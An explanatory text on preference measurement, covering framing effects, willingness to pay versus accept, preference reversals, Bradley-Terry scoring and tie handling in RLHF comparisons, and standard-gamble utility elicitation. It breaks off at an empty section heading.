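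That correction is probably too severe for the disease problem, because Many Labs reported all its results and still found an effect of 0.60. But about 85% of the effects in the meta-analysis came from the disease problem or close variants of it, so much less is known about other moral questions. *Reliability of Moral Decision Making*, a study of 1,040 people, found no significant effect in the trolley dilemma, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Wording may therefore not matter as much in questions about promises or fair prices as it did in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem.

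### Labels and starting points

Labels can change answers even when there is no gamble. People rate the same ground beef more highly when it is labelled "80% lean" than when it is labelled "20% fat". Most researchers think the label brings good or bad associations to mind, as prospect theory's account of risk does not apply here. The effect shrinks or disappears when people can taste the product. It may also matter less for behaviour than for ratings. Kühberger describes a meta-analysis of 25 food studies in which positive labels had a large effect on attitudes (d = 0.82) and almost none on intentions (d = 0.05).

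Using counts instead of percentages does not reliably reduce framing effects. In an experiment in *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims*, people chose between two drugs after reading a replication rate, the share of repeated studies that confirm a result. When the rate was given as 81%, 90% of people chose one of the drugs after a positive description and 49% chose it after a negative one. When the rate was given as "4 of 10", the figures were 82% and 36%.

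A starting point can affect choices even without words. The biologists Marsh and Kacelnik accustomed starlings to getting either one pellet of food or seven. The birds then chose between four pellets for certain and an even chance of two or six. Every outcome was a gain for birds used to one pellet and a loss for birds used to seven. Their choices differed in the same way people's do in the disease problem.

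Changing the starting point in a questionnaire can also change the question by accident. Pannell Discussions' *The perils of asking people* describes a government that wants households to install water-saving devices. It can give a discount to households that install them, or it can cut everyone's bill and add a surcharge for households that don't. The post predicts that most people will refuse to give rich households a larger discount, but will want poor households to pay a smaller surcharge than rich ones. It calls this combination illogical because a smaller surcharge, like a smaller discount, means that poor households save less by installing the devices. The bills below follow the post's example, with $50 as the smaller discount.

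| Scheme | Poor, no device | Poor, device | Rich, no device | Rich, device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal discounts | $300 | $200 | $500 | $400 |
| Larger discount for the rich | $300 | $250 | $500 | $400 |
| Cut for all, equal surcharges | $300 | $200 | $500 | $400 |
| Cut for all, smaller surcharge for the poor | $250 | $200 | $500 | $400 |

Someone who wants poor households to have low bills can refuse both proposals without contradicting herself. She prefers the first row to the second, and the fourth to the third. The two questions would be equivalent only if they offered the same final bills, so a researcher who suspects a framing effect should write out the final outcomes before concluding that respondents are inconsistent.

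### Paying and accepting

Willingness to pay and willingness to accept also differ in their starting point, since a buyer lacks the item and a seller already has it. Ordinary economic theory predicts some gap between the two amounts because of income. Suppose a woman has $20,000, and a given percentage change in her wealth matters equally to her at any level of wealth. If she would pay $20 for a small convenience, she would accept about $20.02 to give it up. But if she would pay $10,000 for an operation, halving her wealth, she would want $20,000 to go without it, doubling her wealth. Her wealth limits what she can pay but not what she can demand. The economist Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that the gap also grows when money can't buy a close substitute.

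Income cannot explain much of the gap between selling and buying prices for cheap goods. In a 1990 experiment, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a mug and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it. They asked others for the most they would pay for one. A third group, the choosers, had no mug and said how much money they would want instead of one. Sellers and choosers faced the same decision, since each would leave with either a mug or some money, but the median amounts were $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers. Income could account for at most the 25 cents between buyers and choosers. The other $4 arose because sellers already had the mug, which fits the idea that a loss weighs about twice as much as a gain.

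Misunderstanding may explain part of this gap. In 2005, Plott and Zeiler found no significant gap for mugs after training participants in the pricing procedure and making their answers anonymous. For health or the environment, choosing between the two questions also involves a judgment about rights. Asking residents what they would accept for the loss of a park assumes that the park is theirs to give up, while asking what they would pay to keep it assumes that it isn't.

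### Leading questions, forbidding and allowing

A leading question pushes people towards an answer by giving reasons for only one side or by showing which reply the questioner expects. Pannell Discussions reproduces a scene from the British comedy *Yes Minister* in which a civil servant asks a colleague about teenage crime, poor discipline and young people's need for structure. The colleague answers "yes" throughout and ends up favouring compulsory military service. After a second set of questions, about war and teaching young people to kill, he again answers "yes" throughout and ends up opposing it. The scene is fiction, but it shows how a survey can get opposite results from questions that each look harmless. Since some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes, results can also depend on which side the last question puts forward.

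Opposite verbs can have a similar effect. In 1941, Donald Rugg reported that when pollsters asked Americans whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, 46% said yes and 39% said no. When they asked whether it should allow such speeches, 21% said yes and 62% said no. Not allowing a speech seems to be the same as forbidding it, but "forbid" sounds harsher. Later work by Hippler and Schwarz suggests that much of the difference comes from people with weak views, who tend to say no to either question because both forbidding and allowing sound like deliberate acts.

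Negative wording also affects choices outside politics. *Framing the Default* discusses an experiment in which people agreed or declined to get marketing emails. The researchers varied which answer was already selected and whether the statement was positive or began "DO NOT send me". Both changes affected consent in the original experiment, but a replication supported only the wording effect.

### Are framing effects irrational?

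The case for irrationality runs as follows:

1. The two versions of a question describe the same options.
2. A rational person ranks the same options in the same way, however anyone describes them.
3. Some people rank them differently because of the description.
4. So those people are not being rational.

The third premise holds for the disease problem, even though each person in the original experiment read only one version. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so if 72% choose the sure option in one and 22% in the other, at least 50% of people would have switched had they read the other version. The figure could be as high as 94% if some people switch in the opposite direction. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that comparing separate groups is therefore not enough to measure how unreliable moral judgments are, and they gave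 both versions to the same people.

Some philosophers reject the second premise. In an example from José Luis Bermúdez, Agamemnon can see the sacrifice of his daughter as obeying a goddess or as murdering his child. Bermúdez thinks Agamemnon can rationally value the act differently under each description, even if he knows that both describe the same act. This is plausible when each description brings out a different moral reason. But as Kühberger points out, it is much harder to defend different attitudes to a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of failure.

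Most of the dispute is about the first premise. The psychologist David Mandel argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". A reader might then expect 300 survivors. If she also reads "400 people will die" as "at least 400", she might expect only 100. The gamble saves 200 people on average, so she is right to choose the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

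Mandel found the framing effect among people who read the numbers as minimums, but not among those who read them as exact. He did not randomly assign these readings, however, so the groups may have differed in other ways. When he added the word "exactly" to the sure options, 59% still chose the sure option when it described lives saved, compared with 43% when it described deaths. In December 2013, Simmons and Nelson reported on the blog Data Colada that the effect persisted in a larger replication that included the word "exactly".

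*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) is the best test so far. DeKay gave 1,697 American adults four problems, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, and varied which halves of each outcome the descriptions mentioned. The table shows how often people chose the gamble. "Gain wording" describes people as being saved or not saved, and "loss wording" describes them as dying or not dying, with similar terms for crops, money and animals.

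| What the descriptions mentioned | Gain wording | Loss wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 1981 | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 points |
| Both sides of both options | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 points |
| Good side of the sure option, bad side of the gamble | 11.3% | 20.7% | 9.4 points |
| Bad side of the sure option, good side of the gamble | 62.0% | 82.3% | 20.3 points |

Complete descriptions rule out the "at least" reading, and they reduced the effect by more than half, so much of the classic result comes from what its descriptions leave out. But a significant effect of about ten points remained, so Mandel's reading does not fully explain the result. Earlier studies had usually found no effect with complete descriptions, but they were small, and DeKay and Dou had already found one in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (2024). DeKay suggests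 the effect remains because "400 people will not be saved" sounds less extreme than "no people will be saved". He added this explanation after seeing the new data, though it also fits the 2024 results.

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie raise a different objection. They accept that two descriptions can be logically equivalent but argue that a speaker's choice between them conveys information. In one of their experiments, people poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one. They were more likely to hand over the cup that had been full when asked for the "half-empty" cup than when asked for the "half-full" one. Speakers tend to mention whatever has risen above expectations, so "200 people will be saved" suggests that 200 is a good result, and it is sensible for a listener to infer this. On this view, the two versions would carry the same information only if the listener knew the wording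 had been picked at random.

McDonald and colleagues reply that critics have to show this case by case, and that people's judgment would still be unreliable if they responded differently to truly equivalent descriptions. The critics' objection is convincing for labels such as "80% lean", because a seller has reasons for choosing them. It is weaker for the disease problem, where people are told to treat the numbers as exact scientific estimates.

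Tversky and Kahneman also asked 150 people to make two choices together. In the first, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Most people (73%) made both of these choices, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together are $10 better either way, with a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When another group saw the options already combined, all 86 people chose the better pair. A similar pattern appeared with real money. Explanations of the disease problem that rely on the meaning of "200" or on a speaker's hint can't account for this result.

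Some framing effects are plainly errors, and the disease problem is probably a mixture of error and reasonable inference. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* adds that violating a rule of rational choice in an artificial experiment does not mean that someone will decide badly in everyday life. Whether a framing effect is an error matters less to a researcher trying to measure values. If evaluators favour a programme because they think her wording recommends it, they may be rational, but she is measuring their guess about her opinion instead of their own values.

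### Writing the description

Researchers can avoid much of this by stating both sides of every outcome, such as "Of the 600 people at risk, 200 would survive and 400 would die." They should do this for every option, because describing one completely and another partly creates its own bias. Even complete descriptions can still influence choices. Gaines's respondents chose the sure option more often after reading about both deaths and lives saved than after reading about either alone, and the choice of verb still affected DeKay's respondents.

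The question should also state the baseline. "Without the programme 600 people would die, and with it 400 would" is better than "The programme saves 200 lives", which leaves people to guess what would happen otherwise. A question about a tax or charge should give the final amounts, which matter more than whether the difference is called a discount or a surcharge. For a policy on speech, "Should the government allow or forbid this?" is better than a question that uses only one of the two verbs.

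When the stakes justify the cost, the researcher can give each version of the question to a random half of her sample and report both results. If 72% choose the sure option in one half and 22% in the other, the majority choice depends on the description, so she can't conclude that the public prefers certainty. Averaging the figures to 47% would wrongly suggest that the public is evenly split. If the figures are 85% and 80%, she can report a majority for the sure option under either description.

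## Choosing, rating and naming an amount

People can also rank the same options differently depending on whether they choose between them, rate each one or name an amount of money, which violates procedure invariance. Researchers call these ways of answering response modes. People weigh the options' features differently in each mode, so an evaluator can favour one option when she chooses and another when she names prices, even if she has read a complete description of both.

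### Preference reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets to produce this conflict. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a modest prize, and the other offered a lower chance of a large prize. In one pair, the prizes were points that players could exchange for money:

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average result |
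|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 35/36 chance of 400 points | 1/36 chance of 100 points | 386 |
| Riskier | 11/36 chance of 1,600 points | 25/36 chance of 150 points | 385 |

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who chose the safer of two bets all three times he compared them. But when he priced each bet separately, he valued the safer one at 400 points every time and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. This pattern is called a preference reversal. If he acted on these answers, he could buy the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer one because he prefers it, and sell that for 400. He would have lost 150 points without playing either bet, and the cycle could start again.

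In the first experiment, 173 men imagined playing the bets. They picked a bet from each of 12 pairs and, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic reported the results for six pairs that had no bets in common. In those pairs, 127 of the men asked more for the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. The men rarely chose the riskier bet and then asked more for the safer one, and 144 of the 173 never did. Indifference between the bets does not explain the reversals. On a scale from 1 (slight preference) to 4 (very strong), men who chose the safer bet rated their preference at 3.10 on average when they later reversed it and 3.06 when they did not.

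Reversals were less common in a second experiment, in which students named the most they would pay for a bet. Selling prices for the riskier bets had been $3.56 above the bets' average winnings, while buying prices were 4 cents below. Reversals between choices and buying prices are also easier to defend, because paying for a bet changes what the player ends up with.

The third experiment used real money and a selling procedure designed to reward players for stating their true price. The player named a price for a bet, and a roulette wheel then determined an offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the amount of the offer. Otherwise he played the bet. A player who valued a bet at 400 points but asked for 500 would gain nothing, and could miss an offer between 400 and 500 that he would have liked to accept. Six of the 14 players still reversed every time they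 had chosen the safer bet, and five did so sometimes. When Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the inconsistency to these 11 players, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after seeing how they could lose points in a cycle, and two refused to change anything.

The effect also occurs outside student samples. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic report reversals among customers of a Las Vegas casino, including with bets that lose money on average. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) found that the effect persisted under stricter controls and stronger incentives, although they had expected it to shrink or vanish. Reversals were, if anything, more common when people played for money.

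### Random error as an explanation

People make slips both when they choose and when they name prices, so some reversals would occur even if everyone had one stable preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether slips could explain all of them. These are the results of their first experiment:

| | Asked more for the safer bet | Asked more for the riskier bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% (a) | 42.5% (b) |
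| Chose the riskier bet | 3.1% (c) | 45.9% (d) |

Let p be the probability that someone truly prefers the safer bet. Assume that people report the opposite of their true preference at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when naming prices. It follows that

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The right-hand side is about 0.29, but p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, so no value of p fits the data. The closest is p = 1/2, for which the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, but one was about 14 times as common as the other.

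This test assumes that slips are equally likely in both directions, which may be wrong. A bet that pays at most £12 cannot sensibly be worth more than £12, but someone unsure about a bet that pays £50 can overvalue it greatly without making an obvious mistake. Random variation can therefore look systematic. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, give an example in which 100 people all find two bets equally good on average, but their choices vary more for the riskier one. With a guaranteed sum as a third option, 12 or 13 of them would choose the riskier bet over the sum, the sum over the safer bet, and the safer bet over the riskier one. Only two or three would make the opposite choice in each pair.

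Loomes and Pogrebna obtained each person's values in two ways to separate random variation from an effect of the response mode. They had 184 participants choose repeatedly between each bet and guaranteed sums from £4 to £11, and estimated from these choices the sum that each person found as good as the bet. The same people stated this sum directly, four times for each bet, by moving a slider that always started at zero. The instructions did not mention buying or selling.

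| Bet | Average value estimated from choices | Average value stated directly |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of £12 | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| 25% chance of £50 | £6.55 | £18.32 |

Participants also chose between the two bets eight times. When Loomes and Pogrebna compared these choices with the values estimated from choices, only 13 people reversed, 12 of them in the usual direction. When they used the directly stated values instead, 117 people reversed in the usual direction and one in the other. Eighty-five people chose the safer bet all eight times yet valued the riskier one at more than £12, the most the safer bet could pay.

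Random error cannot explain this difference, because the people and the bets were the same. People who put a high value on one risky bet also tended to put a high value on another (a rank correlation of 0.92), but their stated values were only weakly related to the values estimated from their own choices (0.17). Collecting more answers in the same response mode would therefore not have made the two sets of values agree. Randomness may still contribute, and Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to a combination of response mode and random choice.

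### Why prices and choices differ

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that someone who prices an attractive bet starts from the prize and adjusts downwards, but not by enough. A bet with a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points needs almost no adjustment, but one with an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 needs a large adjustment, so people price it too high. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point.

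The experiment with buying prices supports this account. Across 49 pairs of bets, more people bid higher for the riskier bet when the gap between the two prizes was larger (a correlation of 0.55), but the gap was unrelated to how many people chose the safer one (−0.03). More people chose the safer bet when the riskier one could lose more by comparison (0.82), but losses had no such effect on bids.

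Scale compatibility is a more general version of this idea. A feature gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer, so prizes in dollars count for more when people price bets than when they choose between them. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990), in *Compatibility effects in judgment and choice*, found the effect outside gambling, in predictions of companies' market values and students' grades. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman conclude that reversals occur mainly because people overprice bets with a small chance of a large prize. Scale compatibility is probably not the whole explanation, because losses were also in dollars but did not affect bids in the same way. That result fits better with the idea that people start from the prize and adjust carelessly.

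A second explanation, the prominence effect, concerns choices instead of prices. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic argue that people tend to choose the option that is better on the most important feature. In one experiment, people considered two road safety programmes in a country with about 600 traffic deaths a year. Programme X would reduce deaths to 500 for $55 million, and Programme Y would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% picked X.

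Other people did a matching task, filling in a missing cost. Someone who says that X should cost $40 million would prefer Y if X cost $55 million. By this reasoning, only 4% of the matching answers favoured X. At $55 million, X saves 70 more lives than Y for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per life. Most people's choices therefore implied that a life was worth at least that much, while nearly all the matching answers implied that it was worth less.

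Scale compatibility could also explain this result, because a cost in dollars would get more weight when the answer is in dollars. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* compares the two explanations using more response modes. People were more likely to favour the option that was better on the most important feature when they chose between options or said how strongly they preferred one than when they matched options or named a sum of money. Ratings fell in between. In decisions without risk, this difference was much larger than the effect of scale compatibility.

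If scale compatibility is the right explanation, people price risky bets too high, whereas if prominence is right, people who choose may give too little thought to how much of one good they would give up for another. A health ministry that needs an exchange rate between money and lives should therefore not rely on choices alone. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say which response mode reveals people's true preferences, and researchers dispute whether people have such preferences before they are asked.

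### Judging options alone or side by side

Answers can change even if the response mode stays the same. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) compares joint evaluation, in which people see the options together, with separate evaluation, in which they see one at a time. In one experiment, participants imagined hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY and said what salary they would pay. One candidate had written 70 programs in KY and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9.

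| How participants saw the candidates | 70 programs, grade 3.0 | 10 programs, grade 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| One only | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Hsee and colleagues attribute this to how easy each feature is to judge on its own. Most students know that 4.9 out of 5 is an excellent grade, but they don't know whether 70 programs is a lot. Seeing 10 next to 70 makes the difference in experience obvious, while comparing the grades adds little to what they already knew.

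Background information can also make a feature easier to judge. An evaluator who knows nothing about an admissions test will react much the same way to scores of 610 and 590. If she learns that the average is 600, 610 looks good and 590 looks bad. If she learns instead that the average is 500, both look good. Knowing the lowest and highest scores lets her see where each score falls between them, so the 20-point gap will seem larger if scores run from 550 to 650 than if they run from 400 to 800.

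People compare many options in a survey that they will later experience one at a time. An employer, for example, works only with the programmer she hires. Separate evaluation is the better guide to features that matter only if people notice them. If a buyer can hear the difference between two loudspeakers only by switching from one to the other, comparing them in the shop will exaggerate how much he will enjoy the better one at home. But some features affect people whether or not they notice them. A programmer with more experience will probably make fewer mistakes even if the employer can't tell whether having written 70 programs is a lot, so joint evaluation serves her better. A researcher who must show options one at a time can get some of the same benefit by stating the average and usual range for such a feature.

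The two kinds of feature are sometimes hard to separate. In an earlier study by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, participants considered ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour. When they saw two settlements together, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. If resentment at getting less than the neighbour would last, the separate ratings are good evidence about what living with each settlement would be like. If it would fade within a week, someone who follows those ratings gives up $100 to avoid a few days of resentment.

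A chatbot's user also usually sees a single answer. The answer's tone affects her only as she experiences it, so rating each answer separately is a reasonable way to measure tone. But if the answer gives a wrong dose of medicine, the error can harm her even if she doesn't notice it, and evaluators are more likely to notice it if they also see a correct answer.

### What each format assumes

Researchers often want to turn answers into utilities, and each format requires different assumptions:

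| Format | What the evaluator does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Gives each option a number | Each step on her scale is worth the same, and other evaluators use the scale as she does |
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two options | The size of a difference in value determines how often people pick the better option, by the same rule for every pair |
| Best-worst choice | Picks the best and the worst from a small set | The same as for pairwise choices, and she applies the same standard to "best" and "worst" |
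| Price list | Chooses between an option and each of a series of rising sums | She switches to the money only once, and an extra dollar is worth the same to every evaluator |

Best-worst choices are efficient: if an evaluator picks A as the best of four options and D as the worst, those two answers give her preference in five of the six possible pairs, all but B and C. A price list replaces a stated price with a series of choices between an option and different sums of money. This greatly reduced overpricing in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, but the experiment mixed the choices with other questions. If an evaluator instead sees all the sums in order on one page, she may just decide on a price and mark the row where it falls.

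### The Bradley-Terry model

Researchers usually turn pairwise choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option i a positive strength πᵢ, and the probability that an evaluator prefers i to j is

P(i over j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

If each strength is written as e^r, where r is the option's score, this becomes the formula for the usual reward model in RLHF.

Suppose evaluators prefer answer A to answer B in 60 comparisons out of 100, and B to C in 75 out of 100. Only the ratios of strengths matter, so C's strength can be set to 1. B's strength is then 3, because 3/(3 + 1) = 75%, and A's is 4.5, because 4.5/(4.5 + 3) = 60%. The model predicts that evaluators will prefer A to C in 4.5/(4.5 + 1) = 82% of comparisons. If they prefer A in only 55%, no strengths can fit all three results exactly. The evaluators may have judged different features in different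 pairs, or their tastes may differ.

Even when the model fits, the gap between two scores shows how reliably people pick one option over the other, which may not match how much better it is. If two answers differ only by a spelling mistake, 99 people out of 100 may prefer the correct one, which gives a gap of ln 99 ≈ 4.6 although the mistake hardly matters. Two opposed answers to a moral question may split people evenly and get equal scores, although each person thinks one is far better than the other.

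Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out a related problem with comparing systems this way. A system can win most comparisons and still be worse on average because it occasionally fails catastrophically. If its answers are better by 1 point in 90 cases out of 100 and worse by 50 points in the other 10, it wins 90% of the comparisons but averages 4.1 points worse.

### Averaging ratings

Ratings can record the size of a difference, but an average gives the most weight to evaluators who spread their ratings widely. Here are three people's ratings of two answers out of 100:

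| Evaluator | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| First | 78 | 72 |
| Second | 78 | 72 |
| Third | 10 | 90 |
| Average | 55 | 78 |

Y has a much higher average rating, although two of the three evaluators prefer X. The third evaluator's gap of 80 points counts for more than 13 times as much as either of the others. That would be right if she cared that much more. But if the first two only give ratings between 70 and 80, a six-point gap may reflect a strong preference, and the average would then rank the answers wrongly. We cannot tell from the ratings alone which is the case. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that converting each person's ratings to a common average and spread does not reliably solve the problem, because the steps on one person's scale may be unequal in size.

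In 2022, the researchers compared two ways of asking evaluators to judge stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. They expected larger versions to write better stories, and human stories to beat those of the smallest version but not to differ noticeably from those of the largest. Average ratings on a five-point scale matched only two of these five expectations, and human stories were rated significantly below those of the largest version. When evaluators instead read samples from two systems and estimated the probability that they would prefer one system's writing to the other's, their answers matched all five expectations. The same people's opinions therefore led to different rankings in the two formats, but this test shows which format is more accurate only if the researchers' expectations were correct.

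### Comparing AI answers

AI developers mostly collect comparisons. Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that they usually train on rankings and keep any ratings as additional information. Some convert ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated answer to a request with a lower-rated one picked at random. This discards the size of the gap between the two ratings. It also discards their level, so a pair rated 9 and 8 becomes the same training example as a pair rated 2 and 1. The preferred answer in a comparison may be wrong, and only less bad than the other.

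Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, found that comparing pairs of answers gave reliable results at a low cost compared with rating single answers. They studied answers that people and an AI system had written from web search results. They hired 420 online workers to compare 1,352 pairs on seven questions, such as which answer was easier to follow and which covered more of the topic. Five workers judged each pair, which produced 47,320 judgments.

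Even reliable comparisons can be wrong. Lambert warns that people tend to be biased towards long answers and certain formatting, and a difference in length is easier to see when two answers are side by side. Gienapp and colleagues asked about separate qualities because, in earlier work they cite, judges who gave a single overall verdict tended to neglect factual accuracy and consistency.

### Ties and forced choices

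A comparison can let evaluators call a tie or force them to pick a winner. Lambert describes a five-point scale with "tie" in the middle and an eight-point scale with no middle option. In the early RLHF work that used the eight-point scale, developers reduced each rating to a win or loss before training the reward model. Gienapp and colleagues allowed a neutral answer to six of their seven questions but required a winner for overall quality.

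How ties are treated affects the scores. Suppose 36 of 100 evaluators prefer answer A, 24 prefer answer B and 40 see no difference.

| Treatment of the 40 undecided evaluators | Share for A | Gap in Bradley-Terry scores |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 60% | 0.41 |
| Force a choice, and they split evenly | 56% | 0.24 |
| Force a choice, and 30 of them pick A because it comes first | 66% | 0.66 |

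The opinions are the same in every row, but the largest gap is almost three times the smallest. Showing A first to a random half of the evaluators would remove the advantage in the last row. Forcing a choice can still be useful if many people would call a tie to save effort, because it can reveal a slight preference. A researcher who wants to know how much the difference matters should allow ties and report how many there were. A result of 60% against 40% has a different meaning if two fifths of the evaluators saw no difference.

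## Gambles and time trade-offs as measures of utility

Pairwise choices and ratings can show which option people prefer, but health economists also need to know by how much, because they multiply utilities by years of life. If full health has a utility of 1 and death 0, ten years with an illness whose utility is 0.7 count as seven quality-adjusted life years. Curing the illness for those ten years would add three more, or only two if the true utility is 0.8. An error of 0.1 in the utility can therefore change the estimated benefit of a treatment by a third.

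### The standard gamble

The standard gamble applies the method of the traveller's lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam to health. To find the utility of living with severe back pain for the next 20 years, an interviewer offers the evaluator a choice between the pain for certain and an operation that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills her at once. The interviewer varies p until she finds the two options equally good. Full health for the same period has a utility of 1 and immediate death a utility of 0. If she finds the options equally good at p = 0.85, and she maximises expected utility, the utility of living with the pain is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85.

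This calculation assumes that she takes the 85% at face value and judges the outcomes the same way however the interviewer sets up the choice.

### Asking for a probability or for a sure amount

The interviewer can also fix the probability and ask for the certainty equivalent, the sure outcome that is as good as the gamble. If an evaluator says $40 for certain is as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing, $40 gets a utility of 0.5. In the standard gamble, the interviewer asks for a probability equivalent instead. When the interviewer later asks the evaluator what chance of $100 would be as good as a sure $40, the evaluator should answer 50%.

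Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, asked people linked questions of this kind about both gains and losses in four experiments. Some people named the sure amount first, and others named the probability first. The two kinds of answer were seriously inconsistent. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) summarize this work in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* and say that probability equivalents give systematically higher utilities.

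A shift in the reference point could explain the pattern Hershey and Schoemaker found. People who have to name a probability may treat the sure outcome as already theirs, so they see the gamble as a chance of gaining something and a chance of losing something. Hershey and Schoemaker also considered random error, anchoring and regret. Random error could bias the utilities, but not in this pattern, and neither anchoring nor regret could explain it alone.

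Suppose an evaluator values money in proportion to its amount but weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. Asked for the sure amount that is as good as an even chance of 100 or 0, she sees only gains and says 50, so 50 gets a utility of 0.5. Asked what chance of 100 is as good as a sure 50, she starts from the 50. Winning would gain her 50 and losing would cost her 50, so the options are equally good when

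p × 50 = 2.25 × (1 − p) × 50

which gives p = 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69. The researcher would record a utility of 0.69 for the same sum, although her values have not changed.

The same reasoning works for any outcome with a true utility of u. The possible gain is 1 − u and the possible loss is u, so she answers with the p that solves p(1 − u) = 2.25(1 − p)u.

| True utility | Probability she names |
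|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 |

If an illness has a true utility of 0.8, curing it adds 0.2 in utility per year, but the standard gamble would measure that gain as 0.1. Loss aversion can therefore halve the apparent benefit of treating a mild illness.

### Probability weighting and the certainty effect

People also do not take probabilities at face value. In prospect theory, each probability p has a decision weight w(p), and Tversky and Kahneman proposed this formula for it in 1992:

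w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

They estimated γ at 0.61 for gains, which gives these weights:

| Stated probability | 1% | 10% | 35% | 50% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision weight | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 1 |

Raising a chance from 50% to 51% adds about 0.005 to its weight, while raising it from 99% to 100% adds about 0.09. This extra weight on a guaranteed outcome is called the certainty effect. It matters for both kinds of question above because each compares a gamble with something certain.

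An evaluator with these weights who values money in proportion to its amount would say that 42 is as good as an even chance of 100 or 0. The researcher would give 42 a utility of 0.5, when it should be 0.42. The result also depends on which probabilities the researcher uses. To find the sum with a utility of 0.75, he can ask what sure sum is as good as a 75% chance of 100, and she will say 57. Or he can start from her answer of 42 and ask what sure sum is as good as an even chance of 42 or 100, and she will say 66. Under expected utility theory, both methods should give the same sum.

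But probability weighting alone cannot explain why the two kinds of question disagree. The evaluator who equates 42 with an even chance of 100 would answer 50% if asked what chance of 100 is worth 42, because the same weight applies both times. Hershey and Schoemaker designed their test so that any theory of this type would predict consistent answers.

### Comparing two gambles

One remedy is to remove the certain option. In *Lottery Equivalents*, McCord and de Neufville (1986) proposed asking people to compare two gambles. For example, the interviewer can offer a choice between a 35% chance of living with an illness and a chance r of full health. Both gambles otherwise result in immediate death. When the respondent finds the gambles equally good, 0.35 × u = r × 1, so the utility of living with the illness is u = r/0.35.

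Bleichrodt and colleagues compared this method with the standard gamble. They interviewed 65 economics students at the University of Murcia in five sessions at least a week apart, about two states of health. Both states included moderate pain and some problems with walking and washing. In state A people could carry on with their usual activities, and in state B they could not. These are the utilities implied by the median answers:

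| State and duration | Standard gamble | Two gambles |
|---|---|---|
| A, 13 years | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| A, 24 years | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| A, 38 years | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| B, 13 years | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| B, 24 years | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| B, 38 years | 0.59 | 0.37 |

The standard gamble gave higher utilities throughout, and these utilities rose with the number of years even though the state of health was the same. The students also answered a question that had a 35% chance on both sides and asked them to name a number of healthy years. If each year is worth the same, their answers imply utilities close to those in the last column. Agreement between two methods is some evidence in their favour, although they could share a bias.

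Two gambles are harder to think about than one. Probability weighting can still distort the result, because the evaluator compares a 35% chance with a smaller one, and people tend to overweight small chances. Someone with the weights above and a true utility of 0.5 would name a chance of about 8.5%, from which the researcher would calculate a utility of 0.24. The Murcia students seem to have overweighted small chances less than these weights imply.

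### The trade-off method

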